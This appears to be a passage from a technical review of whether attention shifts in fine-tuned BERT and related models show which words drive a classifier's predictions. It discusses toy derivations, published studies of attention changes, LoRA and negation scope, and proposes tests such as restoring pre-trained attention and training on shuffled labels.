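However, an increase in the attention on a word can affect the label even when it is tiny compared with the attention on [SEP]. In the toy classifier, the value vector for "dull" has an effect of −3.0 and the one for [SEP] has none. Raising the weight on "dull" from 0.05 to 0.15 would change its contribution from −0.15 to −0.45, while a weight of 0.80 on [SEP] would contribute nothing. The short [SEP] vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured suggest that BERT works similarly. Comparing the shift towards nouns or negations with the attention on special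 tokens is therefore a poor test of whether the shift matters.

Researchers also disagree about whether fine-tuning raises or lowers attention to [SEP]. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review that Kovaleva co-wrote, says that the changes in the last two layers make attention focus on [SEP], and suggests that fine-tuning teaches BERT what to ignore. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) found that attention to [SEP] fell in the final layers, while attention to [CLS] hardly changed. Like the review, it treats attention to [SEP] as a way for a head to do nothing, and it explains the fall by saying that fewer heads are idle as the final layers specialise in the task. High attention to [SEP] after fine-tuning can't settle the question, because Clark and colleagues found that it was already high before.

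### Giving a head equal weights

Kovaleva and colleagues then tested whether individual heads' attention patterns were needed. They disabled a head by giving every token the same weight, 1/L in a text of L tokens. The head still passes on information, but it can no longer weight some tokens more than others.

Disabling some heads lowered the score, but on every task, disabling certain others raised it. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on a task that rates the similarity of two sentences to 1.2 points on MRPC. Disabling all 12 heads in the first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, another task about whether one text follows from another. On two other tasks, disabling a whole layer lowered the score by up to 0.2 points.

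These gains are probably partly due to luck, especially on small datasets, because they are the best results from 144 heads. RTE has only 277 validation pairs, so 3.2 points is about nine pairs. Kovaleva and colleagues don't report repeating the experiment with other fine-tuned models. But choosing the best head can't explain all of the improvement, because disabling a random head also raised the score on average on MRPC and RTE.

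The better-supported finding is that BERT can often do without one head's learned pattern. For example, two heads in pre-trained BERT linked words that play related roles in a sentence, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated", but disabling either one after fine-tuning didn't lower accuracy on any task. The models for RTE and sentence similarity, however, both relied on a pair of heads that gave high weights to words that appeared in both texts. Matching words is a plausible way to do those tasks, but the researchers couldn't find a similar interpretation for the important heads in the other models.

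*When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, an article in The Gradient, describes later work by one of Kovaleva's co-authors that repeated the fine-tuning from different random starts. The heads and feed-forward networks selected for their importance differed between starts, and the selection didn't favour heads with patterns that people might be able to interpret.

### Content words and function words

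Jang, Byun and Shin (2024), in *A Study on How Attention Scores in the BERT Model are Aware*, found clearer shifts between kinds of words. They expected tasks about meaning to draw attention to content words, and tasks about grammar to draw it to function words such as "the", "of" and "can". Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Average the attention weights over the heads in each layer.
2. Remove special tokens, and average the weights of pieces of the same word.
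3. For each remaining token, find the token it attends to most. If that is the token itself, take the second highest.
4. Record whether the chosen token is a content word or a function word.
5. Divide the count for each category by the total.

The table gives their results for BERT's last layer. The CoLA task is to decide whether a sentence is grammatical, and the WiC task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

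| Task | Content words, before | Content words, after | Function words, before | Function words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 1.27 | 1.12 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| MRPC | 1.32 | 1.26 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| MNLI | 1.37 | 1.17 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| SST-2 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| QQP | 1.11 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| WiC | 1.33 | 1.38 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Function words gained attention on CoLA, MRPC and MNLI, while content words gained attention on the last three tasks. But the numbers can't be the shares that step 5 describes, because many are above 1. They fit a different calculation, which divides a category's share of the most attended words by its share of all words. A value of 1 would then mean that a category gets attention in proportion to its frequency, and content words would make up about 70% of the text. On this reading, function words rose from about 5% to 19% of the most attended words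 on MNLI, but fell only from about 21% to 19.5% on SST-2. Even on the three tasks where they gained, function words would still have received less attention after fine-tuning than their frequency would predict.

Jang and colleagues don't report repeated training runs or significance tests, so the SST-2 shift could easily be due to the random seed. The last layer is also where Hao and colleagues found that models with different seeds diverge. In an earlier study of negation, *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, Zhao and Bethard (2020) fine-tuned ten models per task and compared the changes with those from an unrelated control task.

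The link between shifts and task types is also less clear than the table suggests. MRPC and QQP both ask whether two texts mean the same thing, but attention shifted in opposite directions on them. Jang and colleagues explain this by treating MRPC as a task where function words vary and QQP as one where content words vary. They describe MNLI as depending on both meaning and grammar, and take the rise in attention to function words as a sign that grammar matters for it. Because the tasks can be classified so freely, a shift in either direction could seem to support the hypothesis.

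The word categories affect the result too. Jang and colleagues count adverbs, which would include "not", and personal pronouns as content words. Their lists have no category for punctuation, although BERT's deepest layers attend heavily to it.

Step 2 is the biggest problem for interpreting the results as evidence about decisions. It appears to remove special tokens both as tokens that are attended to and as tokens that attend to others, so the [CLS] row would disappear. The table would then describe only last-layer weights that can't affect the label.

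Jang and colleagues also found that, on all six tasks, the layers that attended most to content words were among layers 1, 10, 11 and 12, and those that attended most to function words were among layers 2, 4, 8 and 9. These preferences hardly depend on the task, so they probably come mostly from pre-training.

### How dropping special tokens changes the result

Jang and colleagues present their findings as a departure from those of Kovaleva and colleagues, but both could be right about the same model. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a token puts 0.94 of its attention on [SEP], 0.03 on "film", 0.02 on "the" and 0.01 on itself, and that fine-tuning swaps the weights on "film" and "the". By Kovaleva and colleagues' measure, the change of 0.01 is negligible next to the 0.94 on [SEP]. By Jang and colleagues' measure, the token's most attended word has changed from a content word to a function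 word, which counts as much as a shift from 0.90 to 0.10 would.

Counting only the most attended word can also miss large changes. If the weight on "film" fell from 0.60 to 0.31 and the weight on "the" rose from 0.01 to 0.30, "film" would still be the most attended word, so the count would stay the same.

*Pretrained Transformers for Simple Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2020) likewise found a meaningful shift after fine-tuning BERT to identify which relation a question asks about. It examined the [CLS] row, averaged within the network, and set the values for [CLS] and [SEP] to zero in its plots because they would have dominated the other values. Before fine-tuning, [CLS] attended mainly to punctuation. Afterwards, it focused on the words that express the relation in questions such as "What songs have Nobuo Uematsu produced?" This row is more relevant to the label than the word-to-word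 weights, but the researchers inspected the attention patterns by hand.

Leaving out special tokens is reasonable if they contribute little, and it makes shifts between words easier to see. But it also removes any information about how active a head is.

### Idioms in six languages

Zaitova, Hirak and colleagues (2025), in *Attention on Multiword Expressions*, applied Jang and colleagues' approach to phrases that function as a unit, such as "spill the beans". They used a separate 24-layer BERT-type model for each of six languages: English, German, Dutch, Polish, Russian and Ukrainian. They fine-tuned each model on four tasks. Only topic classification labels whole sentences, while the others label words or names, and it had just 701 training sentences per language.

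They measured the average attention that idioms received from the rest of the sentence in each layer, instead of counting the most attended words. They did the same in the three Slavic languages for phrases with unusual grammar, such as the Russian equivalent of "nevertheless". After fine-tuning on topics or names, both kinds of phrase generally received more attention in the higher layers, except in Russian, where attention to them mostly fell.

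Zaitova and colleagues interpret the increases as a better ability to focus on these phrases, and the decreases in Russian as a possible trade-off between the task and sensitivity to idioms. They didn't test either interpretation, because they didn't measure whether the phrases affected the predicted topics. An idiom may also be unrelated to the topic of its sentence, in which case a good classifier could ignore it.

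Other parts of the attention pattern stayed the same. In the Polish model, phrases with unusual grammar got the most attention in layers 3, 2 and 1, in that order, both before fine-tuning and after each of the four tasks. In the English model, the top three layers for idioms were the same before and after fine-tuning on topics.

### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Many developers now fine-tune large models with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's matrices, LoRA replaces it with

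W + (α / r) × BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices, r is their shared inner dimension and α is a fixed scaling factor. In RankLLaMA, the search model that Perlman and colleagues studied, a typical attention matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 32, B and A together have about 262,000, which is 1.6% as many.

LoRA may change attention less than full fine-tuning does, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (2025) suggests for GPT-2. A smaller change needn't mean a worse classifier. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that a prompt safety classifier, trained 15 times with each method, averaged 84.5% accuracy with LoRA and 84.1% with full fine-tuning. The studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that the size of an attention shift may depend on the training method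 as well as on what the classifier has learned.

A comparison of attention before and after fine-tuning can also depend on when training stops. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025) used LoRA to train a model to represent texts as vectors. After about 100 steps, the last token's attention had moved from the prompt to "man", "driving" and "car". After much longer training, it had spread out again and performance had declined. This evidence comes from a single example sentence.

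For search, Perlman and colleagues avoided some of the problems with special tokens by measuring shares of only the attention that doesn't go to the sink. Besides the rise in attention to rare words in layers 8 to 19, they found that words in the document attended more to the query in layers 8 to 22. Attention between identical words generally fell from layer 11 on, although matching words are a basic signal in search.

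Fine-tuning raised the model's ranking score from 0.20 to 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Keeping the changes to the feed-forward networks, but only the attention changes in six neighbouring layers between layers 10 and 18, recovered more than half of that gain. The most useful attention changes in this model were therefore in the middle layers, whereas BERT's attention changes most in the last layers.

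However, relevance ranking differs from ordinary topic or sentiment classification because every input includes a query. A film review has no query, so a sentiment classifier has no equivalent of the increased attention from document to query.

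## Does a shift in attention show that a word matters to the prediction?

People who treat an attention shift as a sign of a word's importance reason from the difference between the pre-trained and fine-tuned models. Attention patterns from pre-training appear in both, so they attribute the difference to training on the task. Because that training moves attention to reduce the classifier's errors, they conclude that the words that gained attention must drive its decisions.

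Kovaleva et al. and Jang et al. rely partly on this reasoning when they connect attention shifts to a task. Zhao and Bethard argue more carefully that if an attention pattern explains how a model does a task, fine-tuning on that task should strengthen the pattern more than fine-tuning on an unrelated task does.

### The best case for the argument

In the toy classifier, the argument almost works. The score is f = Σ αₜuₜ, where αₜ is a token's attention weight and uₜ is the effect of its value vector. Softmax computes the weights from attention scores, one number aₜ for each token. Raising aₜ slightly raises αₜ and takes attention from all the other tokens, so the net effect on the classifier's score is

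∂f/∂aₜ = αₜ(uₜ − f)

Suppose "the film was dull" is a training text with a negative label. Training reduces the error by lowering f, the classifier's score for the positive label. It therefore raises an attention score if the derivative of f with respect to that score is negative, and lowers it if the derivative is positive.

| Token | Attention weight | Derivative α(u − f) | Attention score after one step | Deletion effect |
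|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.072 | lower | −0.08 |
| film | 0.15 | 0.138 | lower | −0.16 |
| was | 0.05 | 0.026 | lower | −0.03 |
| dull | 0.20 | −0.496 | higher | +0.62 |
| [SEP] | 0.50 | 0.260 | lower | −0.52 |

Only "dull" gets a higher attention score, and it is also the only token whose deletion makes the classifier's score less negative. These match because the earlier formula for the deletion effect is this derivative with its sign reversed, divided by the positive number 1 − αₜ. The first training step therefore raises the attention scores of exactly those tokens whose deletion would make the correct label less likely.

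A larger weight can also make a word more influential. The deletion effect equals αₜ(gₜ − uₜ), where gₜ is the score without the token (0.10 for "dull"). If the weight on "dull" rises from 0.20 to 0.30, while the value vectors and the proportions among the other weights stay the same, its deletion effect rises from 0.62 to 0.93.

If every token had the same effect on the score, all the derivatives would be 0, so the classifier has to learn something about the words before it can learn where to attend. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) describes this order in text classification, where the model first learns to "translate" salient words into labels and then attends to them. Learning follows the same order in Wu and colleagues' theory. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) likewise finds that attention can lag behind the output layer. In its analysis,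 the guaranteed size of the attention shift in the second training step is proportional to the size of the output layer's first step.

The lag can be short. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) shows that in a one-layer model, two gradient steps are enough for the attention query to begin to align with the signal in the informative tokens. These results make it reasonable to expect attention to often move towards useful words. But they come from small models without pre-training and describe only how attention starts to move, so they don't establish what a finished classifier relies on.

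### A word can gain influence without gaining attention

Training also changes the value vectors. If it doubles the effect of "dull" from −3 to −6 and leaves every attention weight unchanged, the score falls from −0.52 to −1.12. Deleting "dull" still brings the score to +0.10, so the word's deletion effect nearly doubles, from 0.62 to 1.22, even though its attention shift is 0.

Subtracting the pre-trained model's attention weights from the fine-tuned model's fails here because it removes any useful attention learned in pre-training. If the pre-trained model already attends to "dull", fine-tuning may only need to teach the classifier that the word is negative. The word then drives the decision because of both stages of training, but the subtraction discounts it because its attention weight has barely changed.

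Studies of which matrices to fine-tune suggest that value vectors contribute a lot to a model's performance. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) reports earlier findings that training the value matrix often gives better performance than training the query or key matrix. On one task, turning questions into database queries, training the value matrix alone did about as well as training all three. In *Theoretical Insights into Fine-Tuning Attention Mechanism* (2024), training the query and value matrices together often matched or beat training all three on SST-2 and three tasks with pairs of texts.

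Training only the value matrices of a deep model can still shift its attention. The new values change the vectors that reach the next layer, which then computes different attention weights from the same query and key matrices. So a shift in the last layer's attention doesn't necessarily mean that training changed that layer's query or key matrices.

Image models provide a more direct demonstration. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024) copied the attention maps of a pre-trained model into a new model with random parameters, then trained everything else. The new model typically matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, even though its attention did not shift from the pre-trained maps. In some settings, the new model also needed the pre-trained model's other features to get the full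 benefit of pre-training, and the result may not hold for text.

### A word can gain attention without driving the decision

Suppose the toy text also contains "slow", and the effect of its value vector is −0.52, the same as the score of the rest of the text. Because the score is a weighted average, it stays at −0.52 whether "slow" has a weight of 0.01, has a weight of 0.90, or is deleted. Deleting a word with uₜ = f does not change the score, whatever the word's weight, so even a large shift in its attention weight would be irrelevant by this measure.

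Words can also gain attention because [SEP] loses it. If fine-tuning halves the exponential for [SEP] from 10 to 5, the sum falls from 20 to 15 and every word's weight rises by a third. The weight of "film" goes from 0.15 to 0.20, although its attention score hasn't changed and it still makes the negative label less likely. The same thing can happen in a small first training step, where the attention score of "was" falls but its weight rises very slightly because the score of [SEP] falls more.

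Comparing the words' weights with each other avoids this mistake. The ratio of the weights on "dull" and "film" is 4 to 3 both before and after the change to [SEP]. In a single head, the logarithm of this ratio equals the difference between the two words' attention scores, but this no longer holds once the weights are averaged over heads.

In a real model, attention scores can't move independently, because the model uses the same query and key matrices for every text. A training step that raises the attention score of "dull" also tends to raise the scores of words with similar vectors, whether or not they help the prediction. The effects of thousands of texts also add up, so a word such as "best" may gain attention because it usually signals a positive review, even in the sentence about lowering one's expectations, where it made the correct prediction less likely.

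The derivation also covers only the attention weights that [CLS] places on tokens just before the output layer. In a deep model, an increase in attention to the position of "dull" can partly reflect other words. Most published measures of attention shift also include rows of the attention matrix that can't affect the label in their averages.

*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) repeated Kovaleva and colleagues' comparison using effective attention, which excludes the part of the weights that cancels out. The last two layers still changed most, so the shift in these layers isn't confined to that part. However, this result is about whole layers and doesn't identify which words matter.

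### How the training settings affect the shift

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, worked out how training changes attention to a word across a corpus. Their main model resembles the toy classifier, with one fixed vector for each word. They give each word an attention score and a polarity score, the u of the toy example. They prefer attention scores to weights for measuring a word's importance in a corpus, because a weight depends on the other words in the text. In the test sentence "is this progress", for example, all three words had negative attention scores, but the neutral word "progress" got the largest weight because its score was the highest of the three.

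One part of each update to a word's attention score is proportional to

ρ = Σ y × β × α(u − f)

The sum runs over every occurrence of the word in the training texts. The label y is +1 or −1, and β is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Each term is the derivative from the toy example, with more weight on texts that the model still gets wrong. Sun and Lu argue that ρ is positive for words that occur mainly with one label and close to 0 for words that occur evenly with both. Training should therefore raise attention to "great" and "dull" but not to "film".

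Another part of the update, which pushes positive and negative words in opposite directions, can interfere with this. Its relative size grows with the scaling factor that divides the attention scores before softmax. The usual factor, √d, would be 10 for Sun and Lu's 100-dimensional word vectors.

In models trained from scratch on film reviews and newsgroup posts with a scaling factor of 10, words strongly associated with either label generally had higher attention scores than neutral words. With a factor of 100, positive words in SST had lower attention scores than neutral ones. The classifier still used the positive words because their polarity scores were large, and its accuracy was 81.2%, compared with 82.2% at a factor of 10. Even with a factor of 10,000, which makes all the attention weights nearly equal, accuracy was 79.6% on SST and 89.3% on IMDB.

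The comparison covers only clear cases. A word counted as positive if it occurred more than five times in positive texts and its signed proportional difference was above 0.5. "Great" in the earlier film-review table scores exactly 0.5, so it would not qualify. The study therefore provides little evidence about words with a moderate association. Sun and Lu left BERT to future work.

The speed at which different parts of the model learn also matters. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, analysed a one-layer model with separate learning rates for the matrices that compute attention and those that turn the attended tokens into a prediction. If r is the first rate divided by the second, then after training time t, and while attention is still well short of its maximum,

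word effects grow like ln(1 + t), and attention scores grow like r × (ln(1 + t))²

The training error fell to almost 0 for every simulated value of r. Nearly all the attention went to the informative tokens when r was 100, but it stayed close to uniform when r was 0.01.

A further experiment by Vashisht and Ramaswamy suggests why attention can stop moving early. They fixed the share of attention on the informative tokens and trained only the rest of the model. In the version with separate value and output matrices, a share of 0.2 was enough to bring the error close to 0, and raising it beyond 0.4 made little further difference. Training moves attention to reduce error, so if the value vectors can remove the error first, attention moves little.

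They also trained one-layer classifiers on the HateXplain posts, in which annotators had marked the relevant words. One version used a learning rate 30 times higher for the queries and keys.

| | Ordinary training | Faster queries and keys |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 55.7% | 56.9% |
| Mean attention on marked words | 0.027 | 0.31 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Sufficiency | 0.41 | 0.32 |

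Attention to the marked words was more than ten times higher in the second version, with almost the same accuracy. Both faithfulness measures improved, but by much less than attention increased. The size of an attention shift therefore depends partly on the learning rates, and someone comparing shifts between two classifiers could mistake a difference in settings for a difference in the words the classifiers use. Vashisht and Ramaswamy warn that sharper attention doesn't necessarily mean a faithful explanation.

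### Negation scope and control tasks

Zhao and Bethard tested whether fine-tuning strengthens a particular attention pattern. They studied negation scope, the part of a sentence that a negation word, or cue, affects. In "I had given him no sign of my occupation", the cue is "no". They hypothesized that in some heads, words inside the scope attend most to the cue, while words outside attend most to something else. They therefore treated each head as a simple detector of negation scope and measured its accuracy with an F1 score.

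Before fine-tuning, the average head in the smaller version of BERT had an F1 of 9.0, but one head in layer 8 scored 53.8. That is only slightly better than treating every word as in scope, which scores 50.7. Always attending to the neighbouring word at the best fixed distance scores 20.4. However, the best head's errors differ from those of the every-word rule, and whether a word was in scope predicted its attention to the cue much better than distance did.

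Zhao and Bethard then fine-tuned BERT on 662 examples from Sherlock Holmes stories to label each piece of a word as inside or outside the scope of a negation. For the control task, they used the same sentences but randomly gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed label, "inside" or "outside". A model can learn this task by memorising each word's label, and information about negation doesn't help. They trained ten models on each task. The smaller BERT reached an F1 of 92.8 on negation and an accuracy of 95.9% on the control task.

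They repeated the experiment with three other models. They also checked whether the same heads detect negation well in both the stories and a collection of reviews, which marks scope by different rules. The table gives the average head's F1 and the agreement between the two datasets, measured by Kendall's τ.

| Model | F1 before | F1 after control | F1 after negation | Agreement before | Agreement after control | Agreement after negation |
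|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 9.0 | 9.0 | 11.1 | 0.415 | 0.409 | 0.516 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12.1 | 12.0 | 13.4 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.531 |
| BERT-large | 5.9 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 0.482 | 0.006 | 0.530 |
| RoBERTa-large | 9.4 | 11.5 | 13.2 | 0.493 | 0.561 | 0.584 |

All four models attended to negation cues more accurately after training on negation, but only the two smaller ones improved significantly more than controls trained on arbitrary labels. In BERT-large, training on arbitrary labels raised the average head's F1 slightly more than training on negation did. Fine-tuning can evidently shift attention in a way that looks linguistically meaningful even when the task is unrelated to the pattern.

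The result for RoBERTa-large is less clear. Its average gain over the control, 1.7 points, is larger than RoBERTa-base's 1.4, but its results varied more between runs, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that no difference exists.

The agreement scores support the same conclusion as the F1 scores. In both smaller models, the heads performed more consistently across the two datasets after training on negation than in either the pre-trained model or the control. BERT-large improved only marginally on its pre-trained level, and RoBERTa-large was no better than its control. After BERT-large learned the control task perfectly, its agreement between datasets fell almost to zero.

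Zhao and Bethard conclude that the smaller models partly encode negation through attention to cues, and that the larger ones may use other mechanisms. BERT-large supports the second point especially well, because it scored higher on the task than BERT-base (95.1 against 92.8) even though its attention shifted no more than its control's did.

In BERT-base, a head's initial F1 had almost no correlation with how much it improved during fine-tuning (0.085), and in the other three models the correlation was slightly negative. The biggest gains in BERT-base were in layers 6 to 10. The best head's average score rose from 53.8 to 67.7, compared with 53.1 after the control task. However, its score varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 7.9).

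This is the most careful study of an attention shift described here, but it doesn't show that the models used the pattern, because Zhao and Bethard measured attention without changing it or deleting any cues. They also note that the value vectors are more directly tied to the classification and need study too. The task labels individual words, so they measured attention between words, while a sentiment classifier predicts its label from [CLS].

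### Changes in the vectors

Merchant and colleagues looked for the effects of fine-tuning in the token vectors instead of the attention weights. For 5,000 tokens, they calculated how similar each token's vector was to every other token's, first in pre-trained BERT and then in the fine-tuned model. The correlation between the two sets of similarities measures how much of the original arrangement fine-tuning preserved. For MNLI, the correlation was still 0.84 in the second-to-last layer.

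They then tested which changes were necessary by freezing the lower layers' parameters at their pre-trained values and fine-tuning the rest. Performance on MNLI didn't drop significantly until the frozen part reached the last two layers. A frozen lower layer receives the same input as before, so its attention can't shift. BERT can therefore learn this task without an attention shift in most of its layers. For question answering, performance dropped when three or fewer layers could change, and analysing grammatical structure required changes even deeper in the model.

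This doesn't prove that shifts in the lower layers are useless in an ordinary fine-tuned model, because the upper layers can learn to compensate when the lower ones are frozen. Equal attention weights also did much less damage to Vashishth and colleagues' recurrent classifier when it trained with them from the start than when they were imposed after training.

Merchant and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning removes linguistic information from BERT's vectors. They trained small networks, called probes, to recover eight kinds of this information, such as parts of speech and which words refer to the same thing. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the probes' F1 scores fell by between 0.2 and 2.2 points. They fell by 5.8 to 20.7 points when the probes used only BERT's input vectors, so nearly all the information from the higher layers was still available after fine-tuning.

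These results weaken the idea that subtraction isolates what matters for the task. Most of the pre-trained structure remains in the fine-tuned model, and the classifier can base its decisions on that structure. But a probe can't show whether the classifier does so. Merchant and colleagues point out that fine-tuned models often rely on simple shortcuts even when richer information is available.

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) found a change that is easier to connect to the label. On five tasks, fine-tuning moved the vectors for examples with different labels further apart while largely preserving their original arrangement. Such a change can make the labels easier for the output layer to separate without any word gaining attention, as when the effect of "dull" doubled in the toy classifier.

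### Tests of an attention shift

Researchers measure a shift in attention by comparing two models, without intervening in either. Kadem and Zheng argue that attention patterns are useful for generating hypotheses, but that only interventions can show what drives a model's behaviour. They cite work in which researchers removed attention heads and found that those attending to neighbouring tokens were among the least important, despite having some of the highest attention weights.

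One intervention is to put the pre-trained attention back into the fine-tuned model and measure how much the loss (the error that training minimises) rises. In the toy classifier, suppose fine-tuning raised the exponential for "dull" from 2 to 4 and changed no other attention score. Restoring the old value lowers the word's weight from 0.20 to 0.11 and moves the score from −0.52 to −0.24. The loss rises from 0.47 to 0.58, but the label stays negative, whereas deleting "dull" flips it. Restoring attention therefore measures only the effect of the shift, which here is less than half of the word's full effect, as measured by deletion.

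Researchers have run several versions of the first test, but none quite fits a text classifier. Hao and colleagues restored whole layers of BERT, including the value matrices and feed-forward networks, and measured the change in the final vectors rather than in the loss. Perlman and colleagues restored attention parameters and measured performance, but they used a search model. The experiment with copied attention maps used images and retrained the rest of the model with the copied maps in place.

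*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) went further than restoring old weights and replaced the attention matrices of BERT, RoBERTa and a related model with constant ones. These are the same for every text, so they can't adjust to where "dull" appears. Replacing all the matrices lowered performance by 8% on average and never by more than 20%, and replacing half rarely caused a major drop. If a model can keep most of its performance with attention that ignores the text, a shift towards a particular word may often be unnecessary. But averages over tasks can hide individual texts in which the shift decides the label.

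The most direct way to test the argument would be to delete the words that gained attention during fine-tuning and measure how much the prediction changes. For a fair comparison, each of these words would be paired with a word from the same text that has a similar final weight but already had it before fine-tuning. If deleting the words that gained attention changes the prediction more, the shift contains information that the final weight doesn't. If not, subtracting the pre-trained weights adds nothing useful. The words would also need to be deleted in groups, because a single deleted word may be redundant with others that remain. None of the studies described here has made this comparison.

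Fine-tuning on shuffled labels would show how much of a shift in attention comes from the training procedure. The texts stay the same, but each gets a random label, so no word has a real connection with the label. If a word gains as much attention under shuffled labels as under the true ones, the task probably did not cause the gain. Zhao and Bethard's control task is the closest published equivalent, but it gives each word a consistent label, which a model can learn. With shuffled labels, a model can only memorise whole texts, and it may do so by attending to rare words that identify them.

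Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds is the easiest test, and researchers have done parts of it. Zhao and Bethard trained ten models per task, and Hao and colleagues found that attention in BERT's last layers differs between two seeds. Neither team reported which words gain attention in every run. Even a word that gains attention in all ten runs could do so by chance. If each word were equally likely to gain or lose attention in each run, independently of the other runs, about 10 words in a vocabulary of 10,000 would gain in all ten. Real runs share the same texts and starting model, so the number of words that gain consistently for reasons unrelated to the label could be much higher.

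Even if a word passes these tests, counting how often it occurs with each label might also have identified it. Sun and Lu's formula for ρ, like Wu and colleagues' theory, predicts that attention moves towards words that occur mostly with one label. The shift in attention adds information beyond these counts only if, among words with similar signed frequencies, those that gained more attention have larger deletion effects. This test also remains to be done.
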